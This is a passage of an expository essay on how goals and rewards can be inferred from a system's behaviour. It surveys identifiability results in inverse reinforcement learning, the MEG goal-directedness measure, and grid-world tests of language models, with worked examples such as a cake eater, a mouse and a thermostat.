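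These results show that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but they are weak evidence about goals. The error on a randomly chosen token is, on average, the same as the average error on all the tokens, so both kinds of training reward the same thing, and one gives a noisier signal. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary and say that they lack an independent standard for which models are goal-directed. They also didn't test whether a classifier trained on one type of model works on another.

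Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a classifier could learn to identify a system's goal from its internal mechanisms. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so there may be no common pattern to learn. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used a classifier to predict each network's task from its weights, the numbers it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

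Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is less damaging to Xu and Rivera than it seems, because Xu and Rivera used activations rather than weights, and all their models were copies of one original. Rajcic and Søgaard's tasks also involved sorting points into groups, which is very different from pursuing a goal over many steps. Still, their experiment suggests that success with copies of one model is no reason to expect success with other models.

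### Larger language models

Later tests on larger models have mostly stated the goal in the instructions and measured how well the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives models tasks with blocks and compares their results with what they could have achieved by fully using their abilities. A score of 1 means a model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore score 1 for an imperfect tower, if its abilities didn't allow a better one.

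Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the balloon runs in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on grids without obstacles to 66.6% in mazes with only one route between cells. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

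These results fit a description of the model as having the goal of reaching the square, but the study doesn't test that description against a device description. The model was most accurate on grids without obstacles, where a simple reflex such as "if the goal is to the right, go right", with similar rules for the other directions, would also be optimal every time. The mazes are a better test because that reflex would often lead into a dead end. Even there, 66.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how a rule such as "follow the corridor and don't turn back" would have scored.

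Arghal and colleagues also found behaviour that the stated goal doesn't explain. When they put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training data that keys help players make progress in games. An observer who allowed only the goal of reaching the square would have to count these moves as errors. Adding "fetch the key" as a second goal, and allowing the model to switch between the two, might predict its moves better, just as allowing a change of balloon improved predictions in the 2018 test.

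The model may make some other mistakes because it represents the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, and it identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches would occur by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good. In the mazes, where only one move is right, the figure was 37.4%.

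## Is the simplest goal the right one?

When a language model detours to a useless key before reaching a square, an observer can count the detour as a mistake in reaching the square or as a success in fetching the key. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone never settles which interpretation is right, and they argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. They write about human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any system with a policy.

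We can split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which here includes any errors and biases the person has. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer now has to find both *R* and *p*, whereas in the maze the planner was fixed and only the goal was unknown.

### Four explanations of a slice of cake

Suppose that someone eats a slice of cake every night. At least four pairs fit.

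| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What a helpful friend would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she wants most | Bring cake |
| No cake | She picks what she wants least | Take the cake away |
| Nothing | She follows a routine, whatever she wants | Nothing, since no outcome is better for her |
| To be slim | She gives in to whatever is close at hand | Keep cake out of the house |

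All four predict that she will eat cake tonight, but they recommend different kinds of help.

A formula can describe giving in to temptation as precisely as it can describe rational choice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive research suggesting that people discount *hyperbolically*, which means that a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. Suppose a dieter divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Eating cake at dinner is worth 4 immediately, while skipping it makes her slimmer three days later, which is worth 10. A week before the dinner, the cake is worth 4/8, or 0.5, to her and being slimmer is worth 10/11, or about 0.9, so she plans to skip the cake. At dinner, the cake is worth 4 and being slimmer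 is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she eats it.

If she padlocks the cupboard on Sunday and breaks it open on Monday, most people would favour this last explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, which covers padlocks, complaints and everything else she would do in any situation, and they prove that every reward function still fits. The proof takes two lines:

For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π.

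A reward for collecting stamps therefore fits her behaviour as well as a reward for cake does.

This leaves a would-be helper without a safe plan. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever plan the helper follows, there is some reward function for which it is at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible. This is because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose the widest gap under any reward function is between a best plan worth 10 and a worst plan worth 0. A plan worth 6 falls short of the best by 4. Under the opposite reward function, the same plan is worth −6 and the best plan is worth 0, so it falls short by 6. The two shortfalls always add to 10, so one must be at least 5.

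### Why short descriptions do not help

Preferring short descriptions of the planner and reward together does not reliably exclude the seemingly illegitimate case of a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate planner-reward pairs whose descriptions are always nearly as short as the shortest.

- The *rote pair* combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of 0 for everything.
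- The *greedy pair* combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with the trivial goal of following π.
- The *contrary pair* combines a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward of −1 for following π and 0 for anything else.

If she only ever chooses between cake and no cake, these are the first three explanations in the table, in a different order.

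Let *m* be the length of the shortest pair that fits the policy, whatever that pair is.

1. Running its planner on its reward produces π. If the instruction to do this takes *a* bits, some program of at most m + a bits produces the policy.
2. To get the rote pair, add "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and a reward of 0. If this takes *b* bits, the rote pair has at most m + a + b.
3. To get the greedy pair, turn this program into the trivial goal and add a planner that picks the highest number. If this takes *c* bits, the greedy pair has at most m + a + c.
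4. To get the contrary pair, reverse both signs. If this takes *d* bits, the contrary pair has at most m + a + c + d.

None of these additions depends on the person. In a language that can express such basic operations briefly, they are far shorter than a description of everything a human being would do.

But under a simplicity prior, even 20 extra bits make a pair about a million times less probable, however long both pairs are. The proof shows that the right pair can be shorter than the degenerate pairs by at most a fixed number of bits, while they might be shorter than it by far more. It therefore doesn't show that the degenerate pairs are more probable than the right one.

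Penalising computing time makes little difference. The rote pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair needs to run the policy only once if its planner can read the reward function's code and recognise its form. Otherwise, comparing four actions seems to require running the policy four times.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising complexity in only one half of the pair. Limiting the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the rote pair, and limiting the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy one. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixed pair, which could follow a routine in some situations and reward the observed behaviour in the rest.

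### Reversing the wants and the planner

The sign-reversal problem affects sensible explanations too. For any planner *p*, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward and then does what *p* would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If "she wants to be slim but gives in to temptation" fits a woman's behaviour, so does "she wants not to be slim, but she plans as if she wanted the opposite and then gives in to temptation". Reversing both the goal and the way she plans lengthens the description by at most one short instruction. Reversing them again restores the original, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most that instruction.

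A goal paired with good choices may be no simpler to describe than the opposite goal paired with the worst possible choices, because a program that looks for the largest number is no longer than one that looks for the smallest. In the maze with 10,000 cells, "it wants to reach cell 37 and chooses well" is about as short as "it wants to avoid cell 37 and chooses as badly as possible". Even if picking the simplest description got everything else right, it could leave close to even odds on whether the goal is to reach the cell or avoid it.

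Someone might object that we could do the same with physics. Physicists explain events by laws and a starting state, but they could instead use an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. They could also put a double negative into any theory. Nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in science.

According to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, so their relative probability doesn't matter. This explains why reversal is harmless in physics but not here, because a friend who acts on the reversed goal brings what the cake eater is trying to avoid. But it doesn't answer the rest of the objection. Physics also has degenerate pairs that are almost as short as the right one, and we trust simplicity there because we expect the right pair to be the shortest.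 Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a reason to think that the right pair for a human is much longer than the shortest.

### What they prove and what they conjecture

They offer this as a conjecture. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one that agrees with human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, and nobody has formally defined that. They support the conjecture with three arguments.

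A reasonable pair contains a great deal of information. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include how strong this bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rote and greedy pairs need none of this information, because in them the person never falls short of her own goal.

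Judgements of rationality also vary, so choosing a pair involves decisions that the policy doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle related to the choices between £3,000 and £4,000. In that work, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

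Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and none has succeeded.

The first and third arguments show that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. A human policy is also extremely complicated, so a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce it. In the large maze, the shortest known program for the target-seeker contains the route planner and the number of the target cell. The degenerate pairs for that system add something to this program, so the reasonable pair is shorter than all of them except its reversal. Physicists have also searched for centuries without finding a complete theory, and we don't infer from this that the true laws are longer than a list of everything that happens.

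The argument from information has a stronger version. Let B list how far each of the person's choices falls short of her own goal. Anyone with the reasonable pair can compute both π and B, so the pair must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. That program is longer than the shortest program for π alone by roughly the number of bits needed to compute B from π. If no short program can calculate people's biases from their behaviour, the conjecture is true.

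Whether a short program could do this depends on how people work. If the brain had one part that stored wants and another that planned, the shortest description of someone's behaviour might well contain both parts, and a short instruction could point to them. If the brain isn't divided that way, there is little reason to expect the shortest description to be. The conjecture therefore seems plausible for people, and much less plausible for a chess engine whose code searches for moves that raise a score. The sign-reversal problem applies to both, whether or not the conjecture is true.

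### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Researchers had long known that several reward functions can fit one policy. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change what the person prefers. Other differences matter, but we can resolve them by observing the person in new environments. If someone walks to the only café in town every morning, we can't tell whether she likes that café in particular or would go to any café, but we can find out when a second one opens. Both kinds of ambiguity arise even if she is perfectly rational. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain however many cafés open, because the planner could follow a fixed rule for each situation, whatever the reward.

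If the observer does know the planner, behaviour can reveal a lot about the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much for several planners, assuming unlimited data.

Someone who makes mistakes in a known way can reveal how much better one action is than another, while someone who always chooses optimally reveals only which actions are best. A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If she chooses cake over fruit on 90% of nights and β is 1, she values cake more than fruit by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If she chooses it on 60% of nights, the difference is about 0.4. If β were 2, both differences would be half as large.

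Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward for taking it. The other, *potential shaping*, adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen now earns an extra 9. Leaving on the next step costs 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the visit adds nothing. If she stays longer, each further step costs 1, which keeps the total at zero.

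Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so an observer with the correct Boltzmann model will learn a reward that ranks all policies as the true reward does (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). This is all a helper needs as long as the environment stays the same.

Recent work confirms that potential shaping is a limit of the problem itself, whatever the method. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this limit as one that remains even with richer data, for agents whose choices follow a similar noisy rule. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, and adds that rewards can also differ in situations the agent never reaches.

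A change of environment can make the remaining ambiguity serious. If cake never makes her ill at home, we can't tell from her behaviour there how bad she thinks it would be to get ill from eating it. Skalse and colleagues prove that where actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward learned in the old one may assign any values to those actions. The proof requires rewards that may depend on the next state. They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats the agent's model of the world as unknown, and examines the range of actions an AI system might take after such a change.

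### What happens when the planner is slightly wrong

These results assume that the observer has the right planner, but no observer has the right one for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that every realistic model of how human preferences lead to behaviour will contain some error. Their analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity* suggests that a small error in the planner often leads to more than a small error in the inferred reward, and that even a very mild error can lead to a very large one.

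In the kitchen example, suppose her true discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.95, and suppose Φ is 10,000 in the kitchen. Entering the kitchen then adds 9,500 to her reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 10,000, which the observer discounts to 9,500. The shaping appears to cancel out, so the observer has no reason to avoid a reward that contains it. But at her true discount factor the loss is only 9,000, so each short visit earns her an extra 500. Because of a small mistake about her patience, a term that should have had no effect gives her a strong reason to visit the kitchen.

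Biases do not always make inference harder if the observer knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), there are two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from both, regardless of which is larger, so her choice does not show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her optimism can tell which it is.

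According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to improve the assumed planner either by adding details of human psychology by hand or by learning the planner from data.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which rules out a planner that follows an unrelated routine in each one. This doesn't solve the sign-reversal problem, because the person could be minimising the opposite reward in every environment. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

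Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people in small grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Six kinds chose consistently: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and two that over- or underestimated the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network served as the planner. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the greatest possible true reward the plan earned. They also rearranged the walls and tested how well each method predicted the person's moves.

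| Method | True reward achieved, average over all twelve | Moves predicted correctly, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start with a near-optimal planner, then learn planner and reward together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

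Learning from scratch gave the best predictions for all twelve kinds of person, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless as goals. The theorem leads us to expect this, because a pair can predict behaviour well even when its reward has little to do with what the person wants. We should read the 2.6% only as "close to zero", because the paper reports the same figure for every kind of person.

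On average, the methods that learned a planner with some extra assumption did better than those that assumed one. But the neural network was an inexact planner, and this lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning, the score for the optimal person rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learning methods. The exact calculation also scored at least 87.5% for each of the five biased people who chose without noise. But it wasn't a general solution, because it scored only 8.7% for the person whose only fault was noise. Better networks might change the comparison, but they wouldn't remove the need for the extra assumptions.

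### Assuming that the system is competent

These experiments depend heavily on the assumption that someone plans well. Requiring a planner to do well for whatever reward it receives rules out the contrary planner, which seeks the worst result, and the rote planner, which ignores the reward. It also rules out sign reversal, since a good planner becomes a terrible one when reversed.

The greedy pair is harder to exclude, because a planner that looks further ahead can also follow the trivial goal. A person who wants to do exactly what she does is perfectly competent, so requiring competence does not rule out this goal. The requirement has to be combined with a limit on what the reward may be about, or with a preference for short rewards that a fixed planner can use. The second option leads back to the comparison in the maze.

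It is also often wrong to assume that people are competent. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that she planned well would conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. The natural explanation is that she underestimated the work. Similarly, if we assume that the cake eater is competent, we must conclude that she likes cake more than being slim, which she may sincerely deny.

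### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* that they can't derive from observation alone: beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. If behaviour and simplicity don't determine the answer, people must already share some such assumptions.

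One such assumption is that people usually mean what they say about what they want. If so, when the cake eater complains that she wishes she could stop, her complaint is evidence that she wants to be slim. Without the assumption, it is just more behaviour, and a routine that includes complaining fits it equally well. The known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiments play a similar role, because somebody has to know what the person wants in those tasks before the learning can begin.

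Useful assumptions have to describe what good explanations have in common. A rule against only the three degenerate pairs would not be enough, because mixed pairs would take their place. The assumptions needn't be complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple ones will be enough for an observer to learn the rest from data, but they leave open which ones would work.

The mechanism that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will show their cards and the better hand will win the money.

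She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call, so we can't infer her goal from her choice. We might be able to infer it from how she thinks. If she follows a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob.

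The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of evidence, because it concerns only what an observer can infer from a policy, and the two programs can share a policy while working differently inside. But to use it, we have to know what the parts of the program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a human brain have no names on them.

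## Does it help to limit what a goal may be about?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs allow a system to have any goal and any planner, but an observer can restrict both before looking at the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. The observer chooses which variables the goal may concern, normally leaving out the system's own actions, and considers only planners that are as random as their level of success allows. The score measures how much better the best resulting prediction is than random guessing. Following Dennett, MacDermott and colleagues hold that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does.

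### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse notices where the cheese is and moves left or right. This gives three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The goal may concern only the last variable. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

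Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Many policies achieve this average. One mouse might go to the cheese 80% of the time whether the cheese is on the left or the right, while another always goes to it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. To turn the goal into a prediction, MacDermott and colleagues choose the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because this choice requires no assumptions beyond the level of success. Here that is the first mouse's policy. They do this for every average utility that the mouse could achieve, from −1 to 1, so they don't have to assume that it is competent.

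The score of a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes when it makes that decision, and *n* is the number of options it has. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The maximum is over π′, which stands for any of the most random policies. For a single choice, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, with β taking every value from minus infinity to infinity. A β of ln 2 gives the policy that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

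That policy predicts the mouse best. It assigns the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the best policy predicts every move with certainty, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The scores measure how strongly the evidence favours a goal over random guessing. Over ten separate trials, a score of 0.19 typically gives odds of about 7 to 1, and a score of 0.69 odds of 1,024 to 1.

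The mouse that does better on the left also scores 0.19. An observer who knew about its bias could beat random guessing by 0.36, but MEG measures only the part of the mouse's predictability that the goal accounts for.

Not letting goals refer to actions rules out many trivial goals. For example, if the goal may concern only the state the system enters next, the system that always switches between states A and B scores 0 when it is equally likely to start in either. It enters A half the time, so no preference between A and B predicts it better than a coin toss does. A system that always goes to A scores 0.69.

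### What the score ignores

Utilities have no natural unit, so a score shouldn't change if we double them all. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has this property. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would lack it. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability under that method would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. MEG allows any β, so halving β cancels the doubling.

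They also prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does can change tomorrow's weather, every policy gets the same average utility from the weather. The most random policy then chooses every action with equal probability, so the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse will do. A constant utility scores 0 for the same reason, even though every policy maximises it.

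MEG gives the same score for pursuing an outcome as for avoiding it, because multiplying every utility by −1 doesn't change the score. If utility is minus the distance from 20 degrees, the working thermostat gives the better output whenever one output is better than the other, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 per decision. The miswired thermostat always gives the worse output and also scores 0.69.

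MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative for a system that does worse than random. This works if the observer has named a utility function in advance. But if the observer searches for the best-fitting utility function, the miswired thermostat gets a full positive score for keeping the room away from 20 degrees. That may correctly describe what it does, but the sign-reversal problem remains for anyone who wants to know what a badly planned system was trying to achieve.

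The thermostat's full score also shows that MEG doesn't compare a goal with a mechanical rule. The rule "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" predicts the switch perfectly too. Orseau and colleagues' test would compare the goal with that rule, but MEG compares it only with random guessing. A high score is therefore evidence that the behaviour isn't random with respect to the outcome, but it doesn't establish whether the goal explains the behaviour better than a simple reflex does.

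### Means that look like ends

A mouse may want cheese only to avoid being hungry tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases, the mouse's score for getting the cheese is at least as high as its score for being full tomorrow. They call a goal like getting the cheese *pseudo-terminal*, because it looks like a final goal even if the system pursues it only as a means.

The proof gives each earlier outcome the average utility of the later outcomes that follow it. Suppose the mouse has a 90% chance of being full tomorrow if it gets the cheese and a 30% chance if it doesn't, and that being full is worth 1. We can then give getting the cheese a utility of 0.9 and missing it a utility of 0.3. Every policy gets the same average utility from these numbers as it gets from being full, so the most random policies are the same too. A goal about the cheese can therefore yield any prediction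 that a goal about tomorrow's hunger can. Other utilities for the earlier outcome might predict the mouse better, which is why the theorem includes the words "at least".

The result requires every connection between the mouse's choice and the later outcome to run through the earlier outcome. The mouse's position after its move doesn't meet this condition, because whether it gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese was. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on the left and the right equally often. It scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for its position, even though it has to move to where the cheese is to get it.

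MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence of a goal. They prove that a system that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's variables capture everything through which its choices affect next week. But this also means that we can't tell from a high score for an outcome whether the system wants that outcome for its own sake.

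### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one extra square up. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

They calculated two scores for each policy. The first used the true reward. For the second, they treated the reward as unknown and trained a small neural network to assign a reward to each square so as to predict the agent's behaviour as well as possible.

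In one experiment, the agent moved at random on some share of steps and took the best action on the rest. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for an unknown reward fell from 26.1 to 0.09. We would want the scores to fall, because an agent that moves mostly at random doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal about squares.

The low score of 2.4 is more surprising. In the other experiment, agents that never moved at random scored at least 16.8 for the true reward. The type of mistake probably explains most of the difference. The planners in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but an agent that sometimes moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a move. No single level of competence fits such an agent well. The reward found by searching can fit it better, perhaps because it gives a smaller penalty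 for the cliff than the true reward does.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent always followed an optimal policy.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for an unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half, though not steadily, while the score for an unknown reward hardly changed. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a mouse always chooses the third of eight doors. If only that door has cheese behind it, "it wants cheese" predicts the choice with certainty, and the score is ln 8, or 2.08. If four doors, including the third, have cheese behind them, the same goal predicts each of the four with probability 1/4, and the score falls to ln 8 − ln 4, or 0.69. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence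 of a goal, because more policies succeed.

But "it wants to go through the third door" still predicts the choice with certainty and scores 2.08. In CliffWorld, the optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares even when others would also satisfy its goal. A reward for only those squares is harder to earn, so earning it counts as stronger evidence.

With one goal square, the score for an unknown reward is slightly lower than the score for the true reward. This should be impossible if the network can represent the true reward, since the search could have found it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best reward, so its result is only a lower bound on the actual score for an unknown reward.

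### When every policy gets full marks

They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, and the observer allows a wide enough range of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the trivial goal of acting exactly as the system does predicts each action with certainty.

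MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and can choose from 50,000 tokens at each position. Each token then adds ln 50,000, or about 10.8, to its score for producing exactly those replies. A reply of 100 tokens scores about 1,080 whether it is a good recipe or gibberish. An evaluator would learn more from a variable outside the text. One of their examples is a system that recommends content. We might suspect it of trying to change its users' preferences but not know in what direction. MEG could search for the utility function over those preferences that best predicts the recommendations.

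Trivial goals can return even when goals don't mention actions, as they did when the state included a log of the last move. MacDermott and colleagues let a goal concern both the situation before a decision and the result, because some systems receive their goal as an instruction. But if a goal may concern both the state a system leaves and the state it enters, the always-switching system gets full marks for ending up in a different state. If each action also leads to a different state, the two states identify the action, and every deterministic policy gets full marks for some goal.

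An observer can make the opposite mistake by leaving out the variable that matters. A mouse that always gets the cheese would seem to have no goal if we recorded only its position. How finely we record an outcome can also change the score. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, and the system may still have one.

Scores also depend on the situations the system gets into. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A goal that fits well in one part of the environment may merely correlate with the system's real goal, which is a reason to combine MEG with tests by intervention. A log of behaviour is not enough to calculate the score, because the observer also needs some access to the environment to know how other policies would have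 done.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use variations on the mouse example to argue that definitions like this one have deeper problems. In one variation, the grid contains no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting it. They say that random wandering then becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

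If this is a claim about MEG, the theorem about outcomes that a system cannot affect is an answer to it, because every policy scores 0 for those outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. They are right, but this is not a problem for MEG if a score of 0 means "no evidence of a goal".

A better objection is that people and animals often look for things that aren't there. A mouse in a grid without cheese might check each corner where it has found cheese before. It seems to want cheese, yet it scores 0 for getting any. An observer could include other grids, some with cheese, or could compare the mouse's behaviour with what it believes. Arghal and colleagues took the second approach when they judged a language model's moves against the map they had reconstructed from its activations. Both options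 need information that the mouse's behaviour in the empty grid doesn't provide.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move. They accept that the same theorem may cover this case. The formula covers it more directly, since a system with only one option can score at most ln 1, which is 0.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's black hole example, the hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. The theorem covers outcomes with no causal path from the system's decision, but an observer might draw a path from the decision to the outcome here because the mouse travels into the hole. The score is still 0 if the goal concerns only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, because every policy then has the same average utility, which is all the proof requires. But if the observer also records the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always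 goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how we describe the situation, and no theorem determines which description to use.

They suggest that the ability-based score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* could help with the stone and the black hole. That paper objects that measures like MEG equate goal-directedness with success at a task. Its score divides a system's improvement over random behaviour by the largest improvement the system's abilities allow. Both numbers are 0 for the stone and the black hole, so the score is undefined, which seems worse than MEG's answer.

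The ability-based measure is more useful for a mouse with a poor sense of smell. Suppose the mouse's nose points to the wrong side 20% of the time and the mouse always follows it. This mouse scores 1, while a mouse that knows where the cheese is and goes there 80% of the time scores only 0.6. MEG gives both mice 0.19 if the observer records only where the cheese is. If the observer also records what the mouse smells, the mouse with the poor nose scores the maximum of 0.69, because following its nose is the single best policy given what it knows. MEG can therefore allow for poor senses if the observer knows about them, but it is harder to see how to include a limit on planning in the same way.

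### Which cheese, and how many mice?

How finely to specify a goal is a harder question. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. More generally, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we can tell a goal with certain conditions from the same goal with one more condition added. For example, a tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time.

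None of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems shows whether this helps. If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" describe the same outcomes and get the same score. When two goals fit the behaviour but describe different outcomes, MEG tends to give the narrower one a higher score. For the mouse with eight doors, "the third door" scores 2.08 and "cheese" scores 0.69, even if the mouse cares only about cheese and uses that door out of habit. Similarly, in CliffWorld, a reward for the nearest goal squares predicted the agent's behaviour better than the reward it was actually maximising. To tell such goals apart, an observer could offer the mouse some brie or move the cheese to another door, but there will always be further conditions to test.

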